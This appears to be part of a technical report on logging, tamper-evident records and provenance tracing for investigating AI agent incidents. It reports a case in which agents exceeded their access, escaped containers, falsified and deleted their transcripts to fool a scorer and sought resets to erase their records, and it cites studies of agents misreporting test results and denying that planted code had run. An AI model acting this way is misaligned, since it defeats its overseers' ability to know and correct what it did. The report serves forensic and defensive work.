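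All of the gain came from simulated customer service, where detection rose from 49 of 274 runs to 164. On office tasks, the checks found 3 violations in 8 runs both before and after the change, and the third set of tests kept its original records. Structured records more than tripled detection where permission previously had to be found in the conversation, but the checks still missed two in five of those runs. The figures depend on labels from three language models, whose majority verdict matched human reviewers on 27 of 30 sampled customer service runs.

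### Time and order

Numbering the events in a run preserves their order even if the machine's clock changes. The numbers can't order events across separate runs, or between an agent and a supplier, so an investigator has to compare timestamps. If the supplier's clock is three minutes fast, a purchase logged at 10:04 by the agent appears in the supplier's log at 10:07. The investigator can correct for this by finding one event that both sides recorded and shifting one log by the difference.

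METR and Redwood Research worked from OpenAI transcripts that had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told them it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running the command that prints the date or by receiving a dated reply from a web server. Many of these clues existed only because the agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have.

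Between two known times, the investigators spread the transcript's messages evenly. If message *a* has time *t*(*a*) and message *b* has time *t*(*b*), then a message *k* between them gets the estimate

*t*(*k*) = *t*(*a*) + (*k* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) × (*t*(*b*) − *t*(*a*)).

Suppose message 100 came at 14:00 and message 120 at 14:10. Message 105 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. The formula treats every message as taking equally long. If message 101 started a nine-minute software build, message 105 came after 14:09.

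The investigators extended the trend before the first known time and after the last if at least four nearby times fitted a straight line well. Otherwise, they used the transcript's approximate start or end time.

The investigators tested the method by hiding one known time, estimating it from its neighbours and measuring the error. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time, and the worst was off by about nine hours. They recognised that this test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the hidden one usually had close neighbours.

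OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. For ten of them, the investigators already had times from the agent's environment, and those times were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and the investigators' estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes. Twenty actions are too few to reveal rare large errors, and the investigators expect that some estimates near the ends of transcripts, or in stretches with few clues, are wrong by hours.

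These estimates are accurate enough to show how the attack grew from hour to hour, but not which of two agents acted first when their actions were a minute apart. If the logs had recorded the time of each event, the investigators could have avoided most of this work.

### What recording costs

Writing the records adds little delay. Hua and colleagues measured less than 20 milliseconds per tool call for their basic version. A version that also signs each record, so that later changes are detectable, added 49 milliseconds, or about 1.3% of the time an OpenClaw agent spent on a call.

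Storing and reading the records costs much more. The part of the repository that OpenAI's agents used as their main message board held about 20 million files and directories, and many single transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). METR's team estimates that its six days of analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The volume also depends on the log's design, because some systems save the agent's whole state after every step, including everything from earlier steps. If each step adds one unit of data, a 100-step run takes up 5,050 units this way, compared with 100 units if the log saves only new data.

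A complete log can expose private data, because it includes every email, invoice and customer file that the agent opened. Hua and colleagues put only hashes of their records on a public blockchain and leave the records with the provider, because the records may contain private data. An operator could similarly store a hash of each document with the event and keep the text in a restricted archive. An investigator could then check any surviving copy against the hash, but if the archived text is deleted, nobody can recover it from the hash.

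Logs can also contain secrets. If an agent opens a file that contains a password, the password enters the transcript as part of the tool's output. OpenClaw keeps its Telegram token in the main settings file, which it also copies into backups, and keeps the keys for its model providers in another file. Anyone who receives a copy of the disk for examination may therefore receive working credentials. Software can replace a secret with a label before writing the event, as in the credential field above, but it may miss secrets in an unfamiliar form.

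How long to keep the logs depends on how late incidents are discovered. The office's credit statement arrives after a month, and runtime logs like OpenClaw's would have been deleted long before then. Legal duties may set a minimum, but an operator can keep small fields, such as run, credential and time, for much longer than the bulky text.

### Shared formats

Different agent products may log the same field under different names. OpenTelemetry is trying to fix this with a common vocabulary for generative AI. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that led to it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. They include fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded.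 They also warn that the provider field may be wrong, because several companies' services accept requests in OpenAI's format.

These conventions cover only part of the worked event. Software records the agent's instructions and the messages sent to the model only if the operator opts in, so a default installation may leave out the text an investigator needs to determine whether an action was in scope. None of the eleven fields for creating an agent identifies a credential or an approval. An operator who wants to record those has to add fields for them, and the field names will differ between firms.

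The vocabulary is also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.39 added terms for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. In May the project had no public timetable for a stable version. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June and had not officially released anything from it by 21 August.

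Companies are adopting the format anyway. In October, Anthropic began publicly testing a feature that sends traces of Claude-based agents to customers' own monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Operators can then hold a copy of the evidence without asking the provider for it. Support for other agent software will take longer. Each new framework requires substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which also describes an experiment in which AI agents do much of the work while engineers review their plans and code.

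Until the field names are stable, archives will contain both old and new ones. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field for the model's provider, but the project's guidance is that existing software should keep using the older names by default. An investigator who searched only for the new name would miss events logged under the old one, so each log should also record which version of the conventions it follows.

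## Whether the records can be trusted

Suppose the purchasing agent's log contains every field an investigator needs, and the event at 10:04 records that the agent accepted the supplier's credit terms. The investigator still has to check whether the agent's software wrote that event, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether other events are missing.

### Authentic, unaltered and complete

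A record is *authentic* if it comes from its stated source, and *unaltered* if its content hasn't changed since the source wrote it. A log is *complete* if it contains every event it was meant to cover. A log can have some of these properties without the others. If a disk fault destroys the last hour of a log, the log is incomplete, but the remaining entries may all be authentic and unaltered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that financial auditors make a similar distinction when they check separately that recorded events happened and that the books contain every event.

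Records can misstate what an agent did even when no one intends to deceive. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines 2,334 public records of agents taking an airline customer service test. To score each run, the test software replayed the correct actions and added them to the same list as the agent's own. As a result, 68% of the records contained actions that the agent never took. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the list showed the full correct sequence.

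OpenAI's agents ran into the same problem on their message board, where anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one of them admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began using *digital signatures*, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. METR and Redwood Research counted at least 19 agents that posted public keys, and 429 signed messages. These signatures could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not that the key's holder had a right to the name. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

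### Chain of custody

The *chain of custody* is the record of who held a piece of evidence after it was collected, when they held it, and what they did with it. Suppose an office technician copies the agent's transcript on Monday, computes the copy's digest, and gives the copy to an outside examiner on Wednesday. If the examiner computes the same digest, nobody changed the copy in between. The digest can't show whether anyone changed the transcript in the month between the purchase and Monday.

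In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI operated the agents and was also the first to hold the evidence. METR's team could request datasets but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign of redaction. That is reassuring, but trust in OpenAI's initial handling of the evidence still depends largely on its own word.

Responders can also destroy evidence while containing an incident. After agents gained administrator access to the package repository and their traffic caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy on 6 July. According to OpenAI, this erased all the messages on the agents' earlier board. METR's team saw only one transcript from before that date and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. If staff copy a system before they reset it, investigators don't have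 to depend on such assurances.

### Hash chains

A chain of custody begins when a log is collected. Software can protect the log before then by linking its entries as it writes them. The links depend on a *hash function*, which turns an input of any length into a short value. The same input always gives the same value, and with a strong function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two different inputs that give the same value.

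In a *hash chain*, the software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *h*ᵢ is its hash, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *H* is the hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

In a toy example that can be worked by hand, *H* multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits, starting from *h*₀ = 0. The log holds four payments: £36, £450, £12 and £25.

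1. The first hash is 7 × 0 + 36 = 36.
2. The second is 7 × 36 + 450 = 702, which leaves 02.
3. The third is 7 × 2 + 12 = 26.
4. The fourth is 7 × 26 + 25 = 207, which leaves 07.

Later, someone changes the second payment from £450 to £45. The table shows what an investigator gets by recalculating the chain.

| Entry | Original payment | Stored hash | Payment after the change | Recalculated hash |
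|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £36 | 36 | £36 | 36 |
| 2 | £450 | 02 | £45 | 97 |
| 3 | £12 | 26 | £12 | 91 |
| 4 | £25 | 07 | £25 | 62 |

The stored and recalculated hashes differ at entry 2, so the investigator knows that someone altered the log and where the alteration begins. (The toy function is much too weak for real use. Changing £450 to £550 would leave every hash the same.)

Whoever changed the payment might also be able to replace the stored hashes with the recalculated ones. The log would then be consistent, and the investigator could detect the change only by comparing its last hash with a copy kept elsewhere. If the firm's software had emailed the last hash, 07, to the firm's accountant on the day of the last payment, a chain ending in 62 would prove that someone had altered the log. The investigator also needs the outside copy to detect entries missing from the end of the log.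 If entry 4 were deleted, the first three entries would still form a valid chain.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed the case in which an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. In their design, the machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer. After writing each entry, the machine replaces the key with a hash of it and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and can't work backwards to the earlier keys, so the trusted computer would detect any change to the first 500 entries.

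Their earlier paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the design's limits. Once intruders control the machine, they can make it write whatever they want. Cryptography can reveal that entries have been deleted, but it can't prevent this. Preventing it requires a medium that nobody can rewrite, and the paper gives the example of a printer that the astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached to a network computer. It also notes that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted computer can avoid the whole problem by sending each entry there immediately.

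### Merkle trees

A verifier checking one entry in a hash chain against a trusted final hash has to work through every later entry. A *Merkle tree* makes this much quicker. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then keeps pairing and hashing the results until only one hash remains. This last hash, the *root*, changes if any entry changes.

Suppose a tree holds four payments and the supplier wants proof that the second is in the log. Besides the entry itself, the supplier needs only two hashes, the hash of payment 1 and the combined hash of payments 3 and 4. It hashes payment 2, combines the result with the first hash, combines that with the second, and checks that the final result matches the published root. The supplier can do this without seeing the other payments.

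Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash. A proof for a log of *N* entries therefore needs about log₂ *N* hashes, as *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) also states. For seven billion entries, 33 hashes are enough, because seven billion is between 2³² (about 4.3 billion) and 2³³ (about 8.6 billion). With SHA-256, 33 hashes take up about one kilobyte.

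In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a tamper-evident log and tested it on 80 million events. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log took up 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have required 800 megabytes.

Crosby and Wallach assumed that the keeper of the log might be dishonest and could show a different version to each auditor. Their design, the history tree, lets the keeper produce a short proof that today's log begins with everything yesterday's log contained. A keeper who has altered earlier entries can't produce this proof. They write that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing", because someone has to ask for the proof and auditors have to compare the root hashes they have received.

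### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies both constructions to agents. Its recorder writes an event with eight fields for each action: the action the model proposed, the automatic policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the material the agent had read, the agent's software versions, and any delegation from another agent. The recorder leaves out the chain of thought, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

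The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, typically of 100, each with its own Merkle tree. It then posts a 32-byte value derived from the batch's root to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The events stay private. If the office and its supplier disagreed about who had accepted the credit terms, either could disclose the event and its proof, and an outsider could check them against the public value without trusting either company's server.

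The measured costs are small:

- Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds. Roughly one event in a hundred took far longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch.
- Each event needed 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log.
- Posting the values for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These prices combine measured computation with assumed fees.

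Larger batches cost less but leave recent events unprotected for longer. At one event per second, batches of 1,000 would reduce the cost to 23 cents and leave up to 17 minutes of events without a public value to check against.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also altered a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last event. Adding the Merkle trees caught those too. Only the public values exposed a *fork*, in which someone keeps a second, internally consistent version of the log. These rates come from artificial workloads and a single run of each test, and the only real agent data in the study were 38 events used to check speed and size. The team concludes that a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a firm that only wants to audit itself.

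### What a protected log cannot show

A hash chain can show that records haven't changed since they were stored, but not that they were true to begin with. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares what coding agents reported with the logs of their sessions. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only text searches through the test files. In another, the agent reported that it had sent its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no command to do so. If a system had stored only these reports, an investigator would have been wrong about what happened even though the hash chain was intact.

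Hashes also can't reveal an action that bypassed the recorder, because it left no log entry to hash. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude log completeness from their goals.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead. When the database was set to confirm writes before the data reached the disk, crashes over five runs lost the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Every hash chain still passed its check. If an agent had issued a refund based on one of those decisions, an auditor would have found neither a record of permission nor any sign that one was missing.

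The remedy was to store each decision before sending it, and not to send it if storage failed. Shaw then tested the service under 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the log. Storing each decision first slowed the service. On the laptop used for the tests, it could typically handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer before delays became too long.

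This safer order produces a different kind of misleading entry. The log contained 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An "allowed" entry in such a log shows that the service permitted an action, but an investigator needs other evidence that the agent carried it out.

### Recording events outside the agent's reach

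Investigators can test an agent's account by comparing it with a record that the agent couldn't write or change. Many agents don't have such a record. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite.

Vispute and Kadam's *Agent Execution Record* design uses three recorders to log tool requests, shell commands and file changes. The agent can read these logs but can't modify them. A program compares the logs with the agent's account and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. If the recorders logged 20 calls and the agent listed 19, with 18 calls appearing in both, the agent left out two calls and reported one that never happened. The score includes the rates of such hidden and fabricated calls, along with how often the tool names match.

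The score measures only the agent's account of its actions. Investigators have no independent record of the agent's reasons, although an action that contradicts a stated reason can cast doubt on it.

An agent's report of what it did can contradict independent logs. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where they could end up running planted code, which left a marker file behind. Thirteen of the agents' final reports mentioned the security problem. Three of those denied that the code had run, but independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. In another trial, the agent later deleted the marker file, which removed the evidence from the final state of the workspace but not from the file system log.

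A recorder that runs on the same machine as the agent is not fully independent, because an agent that breaks out of its container may be able to reach it. Some of OpenAI's agents did break out of theirs. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a stronger arrangement, with recorders at five points that an agent must pass through to act, such as calling a model or a tool. Each recorder keeps its signing keys in protected hardware and numbers its entries. If the log of tool calls goes from 41 to 43, an investigator knows that an entry is missing. But an action that bypasses all five points leaves no gap in the numbering, so this check would not detect it.

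Another organisation's log can be even more independent, but it needs to be complete for the period that matters. Zhao gives a teaching example in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve certain emails through an authorisation server. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server has no approval. If the server's log for that period is complete, the missing approval proves a violation. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Zhao classes that case as undecidable, because the approval may have been in the lost part.

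### Altered records in the OpenAI case

METR and Redwood Research found that at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls whose recorded command or output was false. Every case they found was a small, easily recognised test. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents had learned together how to falsify the records, and shared their results on a message board.

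At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. They expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and reject any flag they had captured in an unintended way, though OpenAI's scorer made no such check. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, not people. The agents also showed no interest in altering their chain of thought, so they often described a test in their reasoning as they carried it out. The investigators would not have had this evidence if their recorder had left out the chain of thought, as Agent Flight Recorder does.

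The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96. The search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the main message board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the false tool calls, and the team learned of them only on its third visit to OpenAI. The searches also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

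Agents also wanted to remove earlier entries, particularly those showing that they had already seen a flag. Many edited or deleted log files inside their containers. This did not affect the transcripts that METR's team read, because OpenAI's systems recorded those by a different mechanism. Some agents recognised this, including one that concluded that the files it could edit were "Not source of truth".

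### Missing records

Some entries disappeared because containers were reset, not because anyone edited them. The investigators estimate that these resets removed the records of 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the message board. They first calculated 7.5% from the resets whose length they could estimate, then lowered the figure for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so outsiders can't check the adjustment.

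Some agents hoped to cause resets to erase parts of their transcripts. The team found no evidence that any succeeded, but a successful attempt might have erased its own traces. The team bases its confidence mainly on the message board, which survived the resets and contained a long history of failed attempts. The team also found weak circumstantial evidence that some resets were a side effect of the agents' tests with false tool calls.

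The message board may have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the repository, which probably let them edit or delete messages. METR's team had no transcripts from those last days. In the transcripts it had, agents sometimes tried to delete messages, but the team saw none of these attempts succeed.

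### Why the investigators largely trusted the record

METR's team judged it unlikely that agents had materially altered the message board, and found no sign of extensive changes to the transcripts. Its main argument is that the tests it saw were far cruder than tampering that leaves no trace, and that agents who had progressed from one to the other would probably have left some attempts of middling quality. The team found none. It also saw no messages announcing such a success, although it didn't search for them thoroughly. Agents also had little reason to delete messages from the board.

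The copy of the board and the transcripts also supported each other, since the team had matched nearly all of its sampled messages to the tool calls that wrote them. To invent or reword those messages without detection, an agent would have had to change the matching entries in a separately recorded transcript. This check is much weaker against deletion, because the team sampled messages that were still on the board. Investigators could test for deletion by checking whether each post in the transcripts appears in the copy of the board, but in this case the result would have been hard to interpret, because the transcripts also contain many posts that agents tried and failed to send.

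The investigators could not rule out subtle false tool calls that their search had missed, changes to the board on 19 July, or edits to stored transcripts after 13 July, when agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's infrastructure. The doubts about the board exist largely because OpenAI did not copy it sooner. If OpenAI had stored a copy of the board, or even just the root of a Merkle tree built from it, on a separate system on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether the messages they received a week later matched.

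## Tracing a resource back to its origin

Once investigators have records they can trust, they can work out where a resource came from. Suppose the office firm now lets its agents browse the web and share a file of notes. One Friday, the manager looks in the firm's shared folder and finds a spreadsheet listing the prices its paper supplier charges other customers. The supplier never published this list. The log shows that run B saved the spreadsheet on Thursday while preparing an order, but not how run B got it.

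### The vocabulary of provenance

*Provenance* is the history of how a thing came to exist and reach its present place. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for recording it. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a car.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities.
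- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does.

W3C's term "agent" covers the office manager, the firm and the purchasing software as well as AI agents. The table describes an AI agent's records in W3C's terms. The *context* is the text a model receives as input for one step.

| In the agent's records | PROV term | In the example |
|---|---|---|
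| A text that the agent reads | Entity | A post on a public forum |
| A credential | Entity | An access token for the supplier's server |
| The output of a tool | Entity that a tool call generates | The supplier's price list |
| A message between runs | Entity that one run generates and another uses | An entry in the shared notes |
| The context of one model call | Entity derived from instructions, messages and tool outputs | Everything the model had in front of it when it chose to download the list |
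| A run, a model call or a tool call | Activity | Run B |
| The AI agent, its user and its operator | Agents | The assistant, the manager and the firm |

One thing can count as several entities over time. In W3C's example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge may be different entities. The firm's notes file likewise needs a new entity after every edit. Otherwise an investigator might link run B to a sentence added after run B read the file.

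PROV also names the relations between these types. An activity *uses* one entity and *generates* another, and a log of tool calls can show both. *Derivation* is stronger because it requires the old entity to have affected the new one. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. W3C does not specify how to tell when a derivation exists. If run B read the firm's holiday calendar before it saved the spreadsheet, the log would show use and generation, but the investigator would still have to decide whether the calendar affected the spreadsheet.

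Another relation, *delegation*, records that the assistant acted for the manager, who acted for the firm. It implies that all three bear some responsibility, but doesn't specify how much each one bears.

### Working backwards through ten events

A provenance graph has these entities, activities and agents as its nodes, and its edges show what influenced what. Since 2003, security researchers have had a standard procedure for building one from a log after a break-in. It reads the log from the latest event to the earliest:

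1. Put the detected item in the graph, with the time of its detection as its time limit.
2. Take the latest event not yet examined. Check whether it affected anything already in the graph before that thing's time limit.
3. If it did, add the source of the influence, draw an edge from the source to the thing it affected, and give a newly added source the time of the event as its own limit.
4. If it didn't, skip the event.
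5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the start of the log.

The firm's log for the week contains ten events. Run A was comparing paper suppliers on Tuesday. The manager found the spreadsheet after event 10, so the search starts at the bottom of the table.

| Event | What happened | Influence | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager gives run A its task | Task A → run A | Adds task A |
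| 2 | Run A reads a forum post that contains a supplier's access token | Forum post → run A | Adds the forum post |
| 3 | Run A copies the token into the shared notes | Run A → notes | Adds run A |
| 4 | Run A writes a comparison of suppliers | Run A → comparison | Skips the event |
| 5 | The manager gives run B its task | Task B → run B | Adds task B |
| 6 | Run B reads the notes | Notes → run B | Adds the notes |
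| 7 | Run B reads the holiday calendar | Calendar → run B | Adds the calendar |
| 8 | The supplier's server accepts the token from run B and sends the price list | Server → run B | Adds the server |
| 9 | Run B saves the price list | Run B → spreadsheet | Adds run B |
| 10 | Run B reads a delivery schedule | Schedule → run B | Skips the event |

The finished graph has nine nodes and eight edges. The search skips event 10 because run B read the schedule after saving the spreadsheet, so the schedule couldn't have affected it. The search also skips event 4 because nothing in the graph depends on the comparison.

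The graph leads back to two important origins. The data came from the supplier's server, and the token used to get it came from the forum post, through run A and the notes. An investigator who stopped at the server would know whose data the firm held but would miss the exposed token.

Some events last over a period, such as when a background program keeps writing to a file. Suppose *P* influences *O* from time *x* to time *y*, and *O* has the time limit *t*. The search adds *P* if *x* < *t*, and gives *P* the limit min(*t*, *y*). If run A had kept adding to the notes from event 3 to event 7, the notes would still have a limit of 6, because run B read them then. Run A would belong in the graph because 3 is less than 6, and its limit would be min(6, 7) = 6. The search would therefore leave out anything run A read after event 6.

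Investigators can also follow the edges forwards to find what else a source affected. A forward search from the forum post reaches run A, the notes, run B and the spreadsheet. It also reaches the comparison of suppliers, which the backward search did not reach. Investigators should check whether run A copied the token there too, because anyone who received the comparison might then be able to use the token.

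Backward tracing can miss a step when the intruder is human, because a person can read a password on Tuesday, remember it and type it on Thursday, and no log records what happened in between. An agent usually carries information from one run to another through files, messages or a memory store, as with the notes in the example. If the log covers all of these, it contains the link between the runs.

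(The procedure also works across several machines, as King, Mao and colleagues, in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, showed, though joining graphs that different organisations hold is harder.)

### Dependency explosion

The holiday calendar is a false lead. One does little harm, but a program that runs for hours can produce hundreds, because anything it reads might have influenced everything it does afterwards. Security researchers call this *dependency explosion* or *dependence explosion*.

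*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a staged attack in which a user kept an email program and a web browser open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. The user clicked a malicious link in one of the emails, and the browser downloaded a program that opened a back door. Tracing this program back led to the browser, where the graph showed 225 network connections, any of which might have delivered the file. Tracing one step further back, to the email program, raised the same problem.

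Timing wasn't enough to identify the file's source. The connection closest in time to when the browser saved the file was to Google. The browser queues file saves, and 21 harmless connections were active between its visit to the malicious page and the save.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, BEEP, splits a program's execution into *units*. Most long-running programs repeat a loop, and each pass handles one email, one request or one page. BEEP observes a program during training runs to find these loops, then adds code that logs where each pass starts and ends. It also logs when one pass hands work to another, because otherwise the graph would lose the link between the pass that displayed the malicious page and the pass that saved the file.

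In the staged attack, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and identified the right email. Across three such attacks, its graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from an ordinary system log, and it slowed the programs by less than 1.4%. Lee and colleagues also examined 94 long-running programs, including web servers, browsers and text editors, and found the loop structure in all of them. However, the graph may lose a real link if passes share work in a way that the training runs didn't reveal.

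### Why a context window makes the problem worse

An agent also runs in a loop, so an investigator could treat each step, a model call and the tool call that follows, as a unit. These units are much less independent of each other than they are in a browser. A browser can load a page without using the text of earlier pages, but a model typically receives the text of earlier steps again at every new step, and any sentence in that text might affect what the model does next.

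The *context window* is the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once, and it has become very large. *No Reset* (2026) tested agents that carried their history from one programming task to the next. With a window of one million tokens, the agents kept nearly all of that history, and their contexts grew to about 900,000 tokens.

If every step can depend on every earlier step, a run of *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between steps. A run of 200 steps has 19,900 possible links, compared with 199 if each step could depend only on the one before it.

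*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how programs such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, like OpenClaw, replace earlier history with a summary or a selection, typically once the text passes a threshold such as 95% of the window. Every later step then depends on the shortened text, which may itself depend on everything before it. But an investigator who has the shortened text can still rule out some sources. If that text omits the token from the forum post and a later step uses the token, the agent must have got it again from somewhere other than the old history.

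A logged tool output may also never have reached the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) separates what a tool produced from what the surrounding software delivered, since the software may shorten a result to fit a size limit. If run B had opened a long document and the software had delivered only the first part, a sentence near the end couldn't have influenced the model through that call. An investigator can remove such links from the graph, but only if the log shows which part of the full output was delivered.

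Some older methods for shrinking graphs carry new risks when used to investigate agents. One hides any file that programs read but never changed during the period under investigation, because such files are often standard settings. In the office example, a rule that hid every item without a recorded writer would remove the holiday calendar, but it would also remove the forum post, because the firm's log doesn't record a stranger writing it.

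Comparing several graphs is safer than relying on one. If the manager had found two suspicious files, the investigator could trace both and look first at the nodes that appear in both graphs. The files' common origin is probably among those nodes.

### Matching the exact value

A credential gives the investigator a much more direct way to narrow down the possible sources. Suppose run B had read 200 emails, pages and files before it contacted the supplier's server. The backward search would list all 200 as possible sources. But the tool call at event 8 contained the token, a string of 40 random letters and digits. The investigator searches the 200 texts for this string and finds it only in the notes file. A similar search through everything run A had read finds it in the forum post.

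This match is strong evidence of copying. There are 62⁴⁰, or about 5 × 10⁷¹, possible 40-character strings of capital letters, small letters and digits, so two texts won't contain the same one by chance. W3C calls this kind of derivation *quotation*, meaning that someone repeated some or all of an earlier entity.

Matching works best if the log keeps the parts of a tool call separate. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a graph that links each *argument*, a value the agent passes to a tool, to its source. An order's delivery address might come from the user's request and its account number from an email, and a single link for the whole order would hide the difference. The system labels a value "unknown" if its stated source doesn't match anything in the record. Because the system was built to block attacks, it treats unknown values as hostile, whereas an investigator would report them as unexplained.

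*Agent-Sentry* also counts how many untrusted sources in a row a value has passed through. It treats two or more as a sign that harmful content has been laundered, meaning passed through intermediate steps before reaching an action. If the firm regarded both the forum and the shared notes as untrusted, the token would have a count of two. Anyone who examined only run B would see the notes as an internal source.

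Exact matching has limits even when the agent did copy the value. If three of the 200 texts contained the token, the search would leave three candidates. A program may encode some characters differently when it sends them over the web, so the investigator should also search for the common encodings. Logging software may have replaced the token with a label to protect it. Matching is still possible if the software also stores a keyed hash, which is computed from the token and a secret key. Entries with the same token then have the same hash, and someone who reads the log can't use the hash to sign in.

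### Values that the agent rewrote, computed or already knew

Exact matching fails when the value in the tool call doesn't appear in the source. Run A might have written in the notes that the supplier's download area accepts "the code from the printer-driver thread". Run B would then have had to open the thread to get the token. A search for the token would find the thread but miss the note that sent run B there.

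An agent can also compute a value. Suppose one email mentions that the supplier's passwords consist of a town and a customer number, and an invoice contains both. Run B could combine them into "Leeds4471", which appears nowhere in the records before the call. Searching for the parts doesn't help much if half of the supplier's emails mention Leeds.

A value such as a common router's factory password may also come from the model's training data. In that case, the run's records may not contain a source. The investigator can show that the value is widely known and that nothing the agent read during the run contained it, but not which training text it came from.

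For these cases, researchers compare meanings as well as characters. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) first tries string matching for values that an agent should have copied from a tool's output, and uses a language model to judge values that the agent should have derived from the output's meaning. For each sentence the agent wrote, *LMLineage* (2026) looks for the best-matching passage in each input document. It compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and attaches a confidence value to the result. If two documents state the same fact in similar words, though, both will match well even if the agent used only one.

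Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguish three routes by which untrusted text can influence a tool call. The text may reappear in the call, perhaps in different words. It may change which tool the agent calls without leaving any words behind. Or the agent may store it in memory and use it in a later session, as run B did with the notes. Their auditing program, NeuroTaint, builds a provenance graph from the finished log and keeps each stored item's origin attached to it, so that the link survives between sessions. It then looks for shared words and similar meanings. If it finds none, it removes or changes the suspected source and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. (That is a question about causes, which tracing alone can't answer.)

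Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios based on 20 real agent frameworks. About 92% of the influences it reported were real, and it found about 94% of the real ones. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that relies on labels and known routes between tools. In one scenario, FIDES could detect that text from a web page had a route into a report, but it would have raised the same alarm for harmless research.

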